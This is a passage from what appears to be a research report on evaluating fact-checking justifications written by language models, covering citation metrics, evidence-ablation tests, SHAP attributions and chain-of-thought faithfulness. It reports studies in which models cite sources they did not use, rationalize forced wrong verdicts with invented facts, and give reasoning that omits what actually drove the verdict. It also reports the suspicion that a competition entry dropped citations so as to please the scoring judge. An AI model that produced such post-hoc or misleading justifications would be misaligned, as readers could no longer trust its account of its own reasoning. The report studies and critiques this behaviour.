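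An article of this kind about Guatemala might quote the prize page on Asturias and then the encyclopaedia on his nationality. Every cited sentence would be accurate, but the article would not explain that both facts are needed to settle the claim, or that the verdict depends on counting a citizen's prize as the country's.

UTS's citation recall of 0.299 is surprisingly low. A document supports a sentence copied from it almost by definition, so a good judge should have accepted nearly all of the system's sentences. Some of the supplied documents had no usable text, and a sentence with an unclear pronoun may have failed because it made little sense alone. The scorer also had problems extracting citations. An earlier version gave UTS 0.389, and the score fell after the organisers corrected the extraction. Even so, the judge probably rejected many well-grounded sentences. Galat and Rizoiu call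 the judge "generous", which is hard to reconcile with this result. None of the papers on UTS, DS@GT and SourceMinds compares the judge's answers with human ones.

Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winning system, Outsider, left out citations that the judge would have rejected. Its coverage of 0.563 fits that explanation, since the four entries ranked below it all cited over 90% of their sources. Galat and Rizoiu did not test this, but they propose rerunning their own system and dropping each rejected sentence instead of replacing it. Leaving out unsupported statements is good practice, but a system that follows the judge's answers may also leave out an important source, such as one that contradicts the verdict.

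### Better citations and a weaker match with the professionals

SourceMinds, the system of Hasan and colleagues, has a more elaborate writing process. A language model first makes a plan in which every point must come from the evidence. It then writes an article of 250 to 450 words and revises it if the citations seem sparse. Both the planning and writing prompts instruct the model to report any conflict between the evidence and the supplied verdict instead of explaining it away, which is a sensible precaution against the main danger of verdict anchoring.

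A separate program then audits the citations in three steps:

1. It removes any citation of a source that was not supplied.
2. It looks for factual sentences without a citation and adds one if an entailment model finds a supporting passage.
3. It removes a source from a sentence if the remaining sources are enough.

Citation precision rose from the baseline's 0.223 to 0.337, and recall from 0.240 to 0.339, but entailment fell from 0.298 to 0.245. Hasan and colleagues conclude that "local grounding does not imply global alignment", meaning that the system can support each of its sentences without reproducing the argument that leads from the evidence to the verdict.

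A simpler explanation for at least part of the fall is article length. The professional articles average 2,105 words, several times SourceMinds's limit. A short article cannot match most of a long one, so the half of the entailment score that starts from the reference will tend to be low even if the argument is sound. Hasan and colleagues could separate the two explanations by rerunning the system without the length limit.

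The citation scores are still modest for a system with its own auditor. The auditor and the scorer used different models, so the auditor may have approved many sentences that the scorer's judge rejected. UTS avoided this mismatch by copying the judge, but its score is less informative because the same model's mistakes affect both the article and its evaluation.

### Higher scores without better reasoning

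These results show that three of the four scores can rise while the argument stays the same or disappears. Entailment is better suited to detecting a poor argument, but wording affects it too. In validation, adding "According to" and the website's name to each quotation raised UTS's entailment score by about 0.010 with no new evidence or reasoning. Galat and Rizoiu attribute the increase to the text more closely resembling a fact-checker's style.

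Entailment scoring can also penalise a good argument. If the professional's article uses Asturias as evidence and the generated one uses Menchú, both reach the right verdict by sound reasoning, yet neither entails much of the other. A low score may therefore mean that the system reasoned badly, wrote briefly or argued from different evidence.

Citation checks are still worth doing because they detect a different fault. They should catch errors like the false statement that Menchú was the first Guatemalan winner, which a reader who knew little about the subject could easily miss. Galat and Rizoiu saw one such success when they added the fact-checking reviewer's name to each cited sentence. The sources did not mention the reviewer, so the judge rejected many of the sentences, and citation precision and recall fell by 0.037. Some checks do not need a judge, since ordinary software can check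 whether a cited address was among the sources supplied, as SourceMinds does.

A justification that fails these checks needs correcting even if its argument is good, but it can pass them and still argue for the wrong verdict. For example, the invented case for *refuted*, based on Alfred Nobel's will, could have a perfect citation score. A correct citation also doesn't show that the model used the source, since some citations are added only after the text is finished, as SourceMinds's auditor does.

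### How well automatic metrics detect unsupported statements

Many metrics rate a whole explanation without using its citations. *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (Marinov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested four of them on fact-checking explanations. Marinov uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the supplied evidence, which is groundedness in this report's terms.

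The metrics work in different ways:

- FactCC is a small trained classifier that checks each sentence of the explanation against the evidence.
- G-Eval prompts a language model to give the explanation a mark from 1 to 5. Marinov used Llama 3.1 8B for this, where the original used GPT-4.
- QAGs turns each sentence into a question, looks for the answer in the evidence, and measures how similar the answer is to the sentence.
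- UniEval uses a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about the quality of a text.

Llama 3.1 8B also wrote the explanations, mainly for 350 numerical claims from PolitiFact. Marinov then added up to three sentences to each explanation. Some additions were true but unrelated to the claim. Others were on topic but unsupported by the evidence, which is closer to the errors language models make. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

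| Metric | Original explanation | With three unrelated sentences | With three unsupported sentences on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| G-Eval | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| QAGs | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

FactCC and UniEval detected when an explanation went off topic, but both gave slightly higher scores after Marinov added three relevant but unsupported statements. QAGs scores barely changed in either case. Only G-Eval's average fell when relevant but unsupported statements were added, and an explanation with three of them still scored 0.87.

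High scores did not indicate correct verdicts either. G-Eval's average score was 4.88 out of 5 for explanations of wrong verdicts and 4.75 for explanations of right ones. This is not necessarily a fault in a measure of groundedness, since a model can report its evidence accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Marinov also compared the scores with each explanation's similarity to the one a PolitiFact journalist had written. The strongest correlation was 0.23, for FactCC. These low correlations are weaker evidence against the metrics than the test with added sentences, because an explanation can be well grounded without resembling the journalist's.

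The study has other limits. No human annotators rated the explanations for groundedness. A language model generated the unsupported sentences, and Marinov checked that they were absent from the evidence using only a similarity measure, so the evidence may have supported a few of them. All the metrics ran on models small enough for a laptop. Marinov expects a stronger model to improve G-Eval, which fits the Japanese study by Niwa and colleagues, where extra text misled the large commercial models much less than most of the small ones. But a strong model's ratings can also be too lenient, as the gap between the language model's and the fact-checkers' ratings of QRAFT suggested.

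### A checking procedure with human readers

A newsroom or developer could combine these checks as follows, starting with those that take the least effort. The examples use the invented five-sentence justification.

1. Use ordinary software to confirm that every citation leads to a supplied source and that every quotation appears there word for word.
2. List the factual sentences that have no citation and count them as failures. Otherwise, a system can improve its score by deleting the citation for the false statement about Menchú.
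3. Split sentences that contain several facts, and have a judge model compare each fact with the cited passage and enough of the surrounding text to make it clear. Use a different model from the one that wrote the article or chose its quotations.
4. Test the judge before trusting it. Add unsupported but relevant statements to some justifications, as Marinov did, and copy some sentences directly from the sources. Count how many of the added statements the judge catches and how many of the copied sentences it wrongly rejects.
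5. Ask a person to read every sentence that the judge rejects, along with a random sample of those it accepts. If the topic is medical or legal, or an error could damage someone's reputation, the person should read them all.
6. Have the same person look through the sources that the justification does not cite. The aim is to find evidence against the verdict, so a source that adds nothing can stay out of the text.
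7. Finally, have someone read the justification from beginning to end without the scores. This reader should notice that Menchú cannot have been the first Guatemalan winner if Asturias won in 1967, and should decide whether a prize for a citizen really counts as a prize for the country.

Anyone who publishes the results should report each score separately, with its definition and the name of the judge model, because an average would hide the difference between an article that cites half its sources well and one that lists all of its sources in a final sentence.

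## Testing whether the verdict depends on the cited evidence

If a model cites Österling's speech as evidence that "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize", a researcher can test whether the verdict depended on the speech by withholding it and asking again. Removing some of the evidence from the model's input is called evidence ablation.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two basic measures track the model's confidence in its original verdict. Here *c* is the claim, *S* is all the evidence supplied, *E* is the part of it the model cites, and *p*(*y* | *c*, *S*) is the probability the model gives to its original verdict *y*. *S* ∖ *E* is the evidence left after removing *E*.

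comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *c*, *S*) − *p*(*y* | *c*, *S* ∖ *E*)

sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *c*, *S*) − *p*(*y* | *c*, *E*)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the cited evidence is removed, so a high value suggests that the verdict depended on it. Sufficiency is how much confidence falls when the model has only the cited evidence. Despite the name, a low value is better, because it means that the cited evidence was enough. The table applies both measures to two invented models that cite Österling's speech.

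| What the model uses | All evidence | Without the speech | Speech only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speech | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Parametric knowledge | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The model that did not use the speech has the better sufficiency score. A model that uses none of its evidence always gets a perfect score of zero, so a good sufficiency score means little unless comprehensiveness is also high.

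Differences in probability can also understate a change near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are both differences of 0.09, but the first cuts the odds from 99 to 1 to 9 to 1, while the second cuts them only from about 1.2 to 1 to 0.85 to 1. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, avoid this by measuring changes in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale the first fall is 2.40 and the second is 0.36.

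### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

Researchers who cannot obtain a model's probabilities can count changed verdicts instead. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, do this with a method called Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE):

1. The model receives a claim and a set of sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that support it.
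2. A program deletes the cited sentences and asks for a new verdict.
3. The program repeats this for four rounds, each time deleting whatever the model has just cited.

In one example, the claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program deleted the sentence that settled the claim, Llama kept its verdict and cited a different sentence that did not justify it.

All the test claims are supported or refuted according to the annotators. Once the relevant evidence has gone, the model should answer *not enough information*, so a fall in accuracy is the desired result. If *a*<sub>0</sub> is accuracy before any removal and *a*<sub>*r*</sub> is accuracy after round *r*, the three scores are:

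- immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>/*a*<sub>0</sub>
- end-state retention = 1 − *a*<sub>4</sub>/*a*<sub>0</sub>
- ideal offset = 1 − (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>)/4

Higher is better for all three, which makes "retention" a confusing name, since a high score means the model retained few of its verdicts. A worse fault is that ideal offset ignores initial accuracy, so a model that answered *not enough information* to every claim would score a perfect 1.

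The scores are easier to interpret when converted to accuracies. On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 83.08% before any removal and an immediate sensitivity of 43.79 (the paper multiplies the scores by 100). Its accuracy after one removal was 83.08 × (1 − 0.4379), or about 47%. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

| Model, on FEVER | Immediate sensitivity | Accuracy before removal | After one removal | After four removals |
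|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.79 | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.91 | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.95 | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 75.15 | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |

Accuracy fell almost entirely because the models abstained. They switched between *supported* and *refuted* in at most 1% of cases on FEVER.

The figures only partly support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. A model's parametric knowledge is the same in every round, so it cannot by itself explain why Gemini's accuracy fell from 20% to 1% as more text was removed. Many of the verdicts that survived the first removal must have depended on the remaining sentences, whether these served as real evidence or merely prompted the model to answer. Llama and GPT-4o-mini are better examples of reliance on parametric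 knowledge, since they still gave the original label for 27% and 19% of claims after four rounds.

The paper also compares the neurons that are most active when a model checks claims against supplied evidence with those that are most active when it has no evidence and must use general knowledge. The two sets overlap by 73.3%, and Deng and colleagues take the remaining differences as a sign of parametric knowledge. But the two prompts also differ in length and instructions, which could activate different neurons whatever the source of the verdict.

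### When the remaining evidence still supports the claim

Some verdicts ought to survive the first removal. Suppose that the evidence for the Guatemala claim contains one sentence about Asturias, one about Menchú and one from the Nobel Foundation's statutes. Two invented models might answer as follows:

| Evidence left | Model that uses the evidence | Model that uses parametric knowledge |
|---|---|---|
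| Asturias, Menchú, statutes | Supported, citing Asturias | Supported, citing Asturias |
| Menchú, statutes | Supported, citing Menchú | Supported, citing Menchú |
| Statutes | Not enough information | Supported, citing the statutes |

After one removal, the models look the same, and both score low on immediate sensitivity. They differ only after the second removal. End-state retention is therefore the safer score for claims with several independent pieces of evidence, though it may still be too low if some of that evidence remains after four rounds.

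This problem is likely to be common in FEVER, where the annotators missed more than a quarter of the relevant sentences. Llama also cited only 69% of the sentences they did mark, so some marked evidence remained after the first removal. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that redundant and unmarked evidence makes it hard to tell whether the model used the evidence or relied on recall.

A model may also cite a sentence it did not use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter question-answering models. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, left the cited passage in place, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary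 of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

For the base model, citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three datasets from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth drawn from the web. If a fact-checking model chooses its citations by matching words, FAE may delete a sentence that did not affect the verdict and leave the one that did. The unchanged verdict would then appear to come from parametric knowledge.

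### Controls for the effect of the edit

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the content of the deleted sentences. Deletion shortens the input and removes some of the context for the remaining sentences, and a model may give different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), a study of systems that search a graph to answer questions, controls for the first two problems. It compares removing everything the system cited with removing the same number of uncited items that the system could plausibly have retrieved. Only the extra loss of accuracy from removing the cited items counts as the effect of the cited evidence. FAE has no such comparison, so some of its reported sensitivity may come from having less text.

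*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removes one news article at a time from the input of a small forecasting model and renumbers the rest. To avoid counting random variation as an effect, it averages three answers for each version and also reruns the unchanged prompts. Of 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, 107 left the written reasoning unchanged. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful by leaving out evidence that mattered. FAE cannot detect this because it removes only the evidence the model cites.

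An experiment by Khan and Bhuyan shows why a control is needed. In one version, they added the four words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The edit reduced citations: the model cited the passage in 79% to 90% of the new answers, down from 100% before the edit, because they had chosen only passages that the model cited. Without the earlier rate for comparison, the 79% to 90% would look like evidence that the added words attracted citations.

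### REAL: training a model to abstain without evidence

Deng and colleagues also propose a training method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL). It turns each training claim into two examples. In one, the model receives all the sentences and must return the correct verdict and evidence. In the other, the marked evidence is missing and the model must return *not enough information* with no citation. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

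*L* = −log *P*(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(not enough information, ∅ | *c*, *S* ∖ *E*\*)

Here *l*\* is the correct verdict, *E*\* is the marked evidence and ∅ means no citation. The second example would be wrong if unmarked evidence remained in the text. For instance, if annotators had marked only Asturias, Menchú would remain. To reduce this risk, three other language models look for more evidence, and REAL adds the sentences that most of them select.

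The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and tested it on FEVER and three other datasets. The table compares REAL with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only claims with their evidence intact. The accuracies after one removal come from the reported sensitivity scores.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning: before removal | After one removal | REAL: before removal | After one removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
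| FEVER | 96.2% | 85.8% | 95.7% | 0.9% |
| SciFact | 90.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 7.0% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5% | 81.1% | 74.9% | 3.3% |
| Check-COVID | 87.9% | 79.8% | 88.9% | 6.5% |

On FEVER, REAL's immediate sensitivity was 99.06, compared with 10.75 for ordinary fine-tuning. The behaviour carried over to scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims that the model had not trained on. In a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, sensitivity on FEVER also rose, from 59.95 to 99.04.

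On Climate-FEVER, REAL was almost 10 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, although Deng and colleagues write that it does not sacrifice fact-checking performance. The drop was probably because REAL abstained more often. Every test claim had a definite verdict, so abstaining before the evidence was removed always counted as an error, even when the dataset's isolated sentences justified caution. REAL chose evidence better on this dataset, with an F1 score of 66.68 against 44.72, mostly because of the extra evidence added to its training data.

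#### A label missing from the baseline

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is less fair than it looks. Deng and colleagues excluded claims labelled *not enough information* because those claims come without evidence documents. The ordinary model therefore apparently never saw that label as a correct answer in training, while it was the correct answer for half of REAL's training examples. A model that has learned to choose between *supported* and *refuted* will probably keep doing so when the evidence is removed, even if its verdicts had depended on that evidence.

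The missing label can explain why the ordinary model kept giving verdicts, but not why 86% of them were still correct. Guessing between two labels that are about equally common in FEVER would give roughly 50%. Accuracy hardly changed after the first round and was still 85.6% after the fourth. The model must have been using something other than the sentences it cited, such as parametric knowledge, clues in the wording of the claims or evidence it never cited. A better baseline would also be trained on FEVER's *not enough information* claims, with sentences from related Wikipedia pages as their evidence.

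#### A test that rewards what REAL was trained to do

REAL learns to abstain when a program removes the evidence, and FAE gives a high score for the same behavior. The score of 99 therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weaker proof that the model's verdict depends on the content of the evidence when the evidence is present.

For example, the model might have learned to answer from parametric knowledge whenever a sentence closely resembles the claim, and to abstain otherwise. This shortcut would produce excellent FAE scores, but the model would give the same verdict even if the sentence contradicted the claim. FAE cannot detect the shortcut because it only deletes sentences and never changes their content.

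### Scoring each piece of evidence with LIME and SHAP

Deleting all the cited sentences at once does not show how much each of them contributed. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, answer this question with LIME and SHAP, two general methods for explaining a model's output from the outside. Both run the model many times on the same claim with different subsets of the evidence. They then approximate its prediction as a sum:

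prediction ≈ intercept + contribution of evidence 1 + contribution of evidence 2 + …

LIME removes pieces at random and fits this equation to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which average the effect of adding a piece of evidence over every order in which the pieces could arrive. If *F*(*T*) is the model's prediction with the subset of evidence *T*, and there are *n* pieces in total, the contribution of piece *j* is:

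φ(*j*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*F*(*T* with *j*) − *F*(*T*)]

The sum covers every subset *T* that does not contain *j*. In practice, SHAP estimates it from a sample of subsets.

This helps with redundant evidence. In the middle column of the table, the evidence is one sentence about Asturias and another about Menchú, and either is enough to support the Guatemala claim. In the last column, the evidence is the 1967 prize page and the sentence about Asturias's nationality, and the claim needs both. The probabilities of *supported* are invented.

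| Evidence in the input | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First piece only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second piece only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fall in probability after removing one piece | 0 | 0.7 |
| SHAP contribution of each piece | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When two evidence sentences are each enough to support the verdict, removing only one has no effect, so a simple ablation would wrongly suggest that neither matters. SHAP gives credit to both, but it gives the same scores when the sentences support the verdict only together. A reader would therefore also need the ablation result to tell an evidence chain from two independent reasons.

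The intercept, 0.2 in this example, is the part that the equation does not attribute to any piece of evidence. A high intercept with small contributions suggests that the verdict did not come from the evidence. The intercept can reflect parametric knowledge, the wording of the claim or a bias toward one label, and its size does not show which.

Bussotti and colleagues added irrelevant material to the evidence in four datasets and applied both methods to three fact-checking models. One was RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. When it refuted claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset that combines text and tables, the contribution came mostly from relevant evidence, but when it supported them, only the intercept stood out. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa labels a claim as supported when it finds nothing against it. Such a model might well accept the Guatemala claim, but it could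 equally accept the same claim about a country with no laureates.

The joint system by Atanasova and colleagues extracts sentences as its explanation, but its verdicts depended little on any single piece of evidence. The average contribution of the most influential piece was at most 0.2 for *supported* and *refuted* verdicts on any dataset. The sentences it quotes may therefore be relevant and accurate but still explain little about its verdict. Llama-3.1-70B seemed to use the evidence more, but those results are rougher because the researchers ran it on 100 subsets per claim instead of 500 to save time. They did not apply the methods to GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have needed hundreds of paid queries for each explanation.

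The study also tests how well LIME and SHAP separate the evidence marked by annotators from the added noise. SHAP had higher accuracy than LIME in 62% of comparisons. This is a questionable test of faithfulness, because if a model relied on irrelevant sentences, a faithful method would give those sentences high scores and be penalized for it. The results also depend on the threshold used to label each contribution "useful" or "noise", and the researchers set that threshold separately for each model and dataset.

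### Swapping the evidence while the claim stays the same

Replacing evidence can reveal shortcuts that deletion misses. If the claim stays the same and only the evidence changes, a model that relies on the claim's wording will give the same verdict both times.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) reports such swaps on FEVER with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and an even smaller model trained from scratch. An added classifier predicted the label from the model's internal states, averaged over a chosen part of the input. Using GPT-2's states for the evidence text, the classifier was right for about 44% of claims. After a swap, it gave the label that matched the new evidence about 46% of the time and the original label about 23%.

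In the model trained from scratch, a classifier that used the states for the whole input was right 99.0% of the time and followed the new evidence in 97.2% of swaps. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute the high accuracy to clues in the wording of the claim, but a classifier that relied only on the claim could not change its answer when only the evidence changed. The order of the input is a better explanation. These models read from left to right, and the evidence comes before the claim, so their states for the claim can reflect both texts, while their states for the evidence cannot reflect the claim.

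The swap results also describe the added classifier, not the verdict the model writes, and the paper's main finding is that the two can differ. In another experiment, on computer code, a classifier could recover the correct facts from the model's states almost perfectly while the model wrote fluent explanations of a different algorithm. The swap method is therefore more useful here than the numbers, but a swap test for fact-checking should record the written verdict.

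### When a model should not follow the evidence

A model that always follows its evidence will also follow false evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked for verdicts without evidence, repeating each question to see whether the answer was stable. They then gave each model false evidence where its first verdict had been right, and true evidence where it had been wrong.

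When DeepSeek-v3 was consistently right at first, it kept its verdict against false evidence 72% of the time. When it was consistently wrong, true evidence corrected it 41% of the time. GPT-4o-mini kept its correct verdicts 40% of the time and was corrected 25% of the time, so false evidence was more likely to mislead it than true evidence was to correct it. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

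FAE and swap tests would count DeepSeek's resistance to false evidence as a failure to depend on the evidence, but a fact-checker would want the model to detect that a retrieved page gave the wrong year for Asturias's prize. An explanation of a verdict that goes against the evidence is faithful if it discloses the conflict, as in "The page gives 1966, but this conflicts with other knowledge that the prize was in 1967." It would be unfaithful if it cited the page as support for 1967.

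### Tests on frontier models from 2026

The models in the FAE study are small or dated, and stronger ones may behave differently. Three studies of 2026 frontier models are relevant, though none removes the sentences a model cited.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with three kinds of evidence. The table shows how many verdicts were right.

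| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| Found by a simple word-matching search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Chosen by human annotators | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

Opus hardly needed evidence to be accurate on these claims. On AVeriTeC, good evidence added only four correct verdicts, perhaps because Opus's training data included the published fact-checks. But poor evidence led it to miss 27 verdicts that it could have got right from parametric knowledge, so it did not ignore the evidence it received. Many of the 27 may have been answers of *not enough information*, which would be reasonable given useless search results, though the scoring treats them as wrong. Either way, a model that is accurate without evidence may still use evidence when it has some.

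A competition on scientific claims comes close to a swap test. Each claim appears twice, once with the original table or figure from a paper and once with a slightly altered copy that no longer supports it. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SciTrue* that Claude Fable 5 labelled both versions correctly for 98.15% of pairs in the blind test.

A rule that Bao and colleagues added probably raised that figure. It finds the two versions of each claim and requires one to be labelled supported and the other refuted. In development, the rule raised the score of a group of models from 72.2% to 93.5%. The system still has to decide which version the evidence supports better, and a model that ignored the tables and figures would be right only about half the time. Fable's choice therefore depended on small details of the evidence.

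Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on biological hypotheses, revealing up to 16 experimental results one at a time and asking for a new probability after each. On average, supporting results raised the probability, refuting results lowered it and inconclusive ones had little effect. But the models tended to react more strongly than the results justified, and the order of the evidence affected their answers. Their probabilities were also no more accurate overall than a constant forecast of 50%.

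Together, these results make it unlikely that current frontier models generally ignore their evidence. However, they do not show that the sentence a model cites determined its verdict, and readers of the justification need to know whether it did.

### Combining removal and replacement

A developer could test a current model by combining the methods. The Guatemala claim is a poor choice for a swap, because no single sentence could refute it. A narrower claim works better, such as "Miguel Ángel Asturias won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967", with the prize page as the cited source. Three kinds of model would respond differently:

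| Change to the evidence | Reads the page | Relies on parametric knowledge | Checks only that a relevant page is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Remove an uncited page of similar length | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Remove the prize page | Not enough information | Supported | Not enough information |
| Change the year on the prize page to 1966 | Refuted | Supported | Supported |

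Removing the cited evidence identifies the model that relies on parametric knowledge, and changing the year exposes the shortcut that FAE would miss. The developer should first check that no other page gives the date of the prize, and should run each version several times. A model that reports a conflict between the false year and its parametric knowledge has used both sources, so it needs a separate category.

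Results are easier to interpret when the claims are about events after the model's training ended, because the model cannot have learned the answers. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 such claims from Wikipedia's record of events in 2024 and 2025. A model released in 2026 would need newer ones. The developer should also test older claims, because parametric knowledge is most likely to replace the evidence when the model has already learned the answer.

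## Testing whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This text, called a *chain of thought*, looks like a record of how the model decided, and a system may show it to readers as the justification. To find out whether it is such a record, researchers have to ask whether the text influenced the verdict and, separately, whether it names everything that did.

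### Influence and disclosure

Suppose the prompt for the claim "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize" includes the note "A professional fact-checker has rated this claim refuted", and the note changes the model's verdict from *supported* to *refuted*. The invented cases below show that the two questions can have different answers.

| Text | When the model writes it | Did it influence the verdict? | Does it name the note? |
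|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel's will leaves each prize to a person, so a country cannot win one." | Before the verdict, which would be *supported* with different reasoning | Yes | No |
| The same text | Before the verdict, which would be *refuted* with any reasoning | No | No |
| "The verdict follows the fact-checker's rating." | After the verdict | No | Yes |
| "The fact-checker is probably right, because Nobel's will leaves each prize to a person." | Before the verdict, which would be *supported* with different reasoning | Yes | Yes |

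Even when a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, it may have settled on the verdict before the first word, and the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the decision. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) use *causal faithfulness* for the influence of the text on the answer, and *explanatory faithfulness* for how well the text reflects the way the model decided.

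In an early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), researchers cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could answer most of the science questions without any reasoning, which may be why the reasoning mattered so little. By the same logic, reasoning probably matters less when one sentence settles a claim than when the model has to combine several documents.

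### Forcing the verdict or the justification

Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA-8B, the model studied in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026), starts with a row of blanks. At each step it estimates what belongs in every blank, then fills the one it is most confident about. Each new word can affect its estimates for all the remaining blanks, including those earlier in the text. A researcher can therefore fix the verdict and let the model write a justification around it, or fix the justification and leave only the verdict blank.

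The test used AVeriTeC's 500 development claims with the annotators' evidence and allowed only two verdicts, *supported* and *refuted*. The output was 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), with about 48 for the justification.

LLaDA's accuracy was 86.2% when the prompt asked for the verdict first and 89.0% when it asked for the justification first. In both cases, the model filled in the verdict within the first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards. Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had written a given share of the text:

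| Share of the text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter made little difference because it was mostly punctuation and field names that the output format required. After that, accuracy fell as the justification grew. The model often had the right verdict early but changed it as errors built up in the text, which Devasier calls *refinement drift*.

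The next experiment forced LLaDA to write a justification around a wrong verdict. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged that 44% of the justifications contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one, 37% defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, 13% invented facts, and 6% had other faults. The 44% is a better result than one might expect from a system that uses verdict anchoring.

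In the last experiment, Devasier reversed the direction by giving LLaDA the justifications from the forced-verdict test, masking words such as "true" and "refuted", and having it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with the human justifications from AVeriTeC. One true claim said that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The corrupted justification gave the date as 26 September, although the evidence contained no dates, and LLaDA refuted the claim.

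The gap between 57.3% and 97.1% shows that LLaDA's verdict can depend heavily on a justification it is given. However, the paper does not make clear whether the "corrupted" set left out the 44% of justifications that argued for the correct verdict. If it kept them, the effect of truly bad justifications may be larger than the average suggests. The human justifications may also reveal the verdict even without the masked words, for example by calling something a "hoax", so the 97.1% may partly measure how well LLaDA recognises a conclusion that someone else has reached.

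LLaDA also strongly favoured *refuted*. With the corrupted justifications, it correctly classified 73.4% of refuted claims but only 17.2% of supported ones. These figures average to 57.3% only if about 71% of the claims were refuted. Always answering *refuted* would then score about 71%, and LLaDA did hardly any better than that when it had to write 90% of the text first.

### How an early verdict can depend on later text

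The early verdict and the dependence on the justification occur under different conditions, so they do not conflict. When LLaDA writes freely, it fills in the verdict early and does not revise it. The rest of the justification therefore cannot change the verdict, although the verdict can shape the justification. When a researcher keeps the verdict blank, the model estimates it again at every step from the text it has written so far.

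In an invented run on the Guatemala claim, LLaDA's best estimate at the third step is *supported*. If it can fill in the verdict then, the answer stays *supported* whatever text follows. If it has to fill in the verdict later, it might first write "Asturias, a Mexican novelist", and its estimate could then change to *refuted*. The text would influence the verdict only in the second case.

The experiments show that LLaDA can use a justification, but not that it normally does or that reasoning generally harms fact-checking. LLaDA-8B is a small model, and 48 tokens leave little room to correct a mistake. The annotators' evidence made the task easier than a real search would, which may have made an early verdict unusually reliable. Devasier ran each test once. Repeating a run would add nothing, because LLaDA gives the same output for the same prompt, but small changes to the prompt might have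 produced different results. Only one judge model sorted the justifications into honest and faulty ones, using categories that came from a manual review of about 50 cases.

### Inserting a word and rebuilding the input

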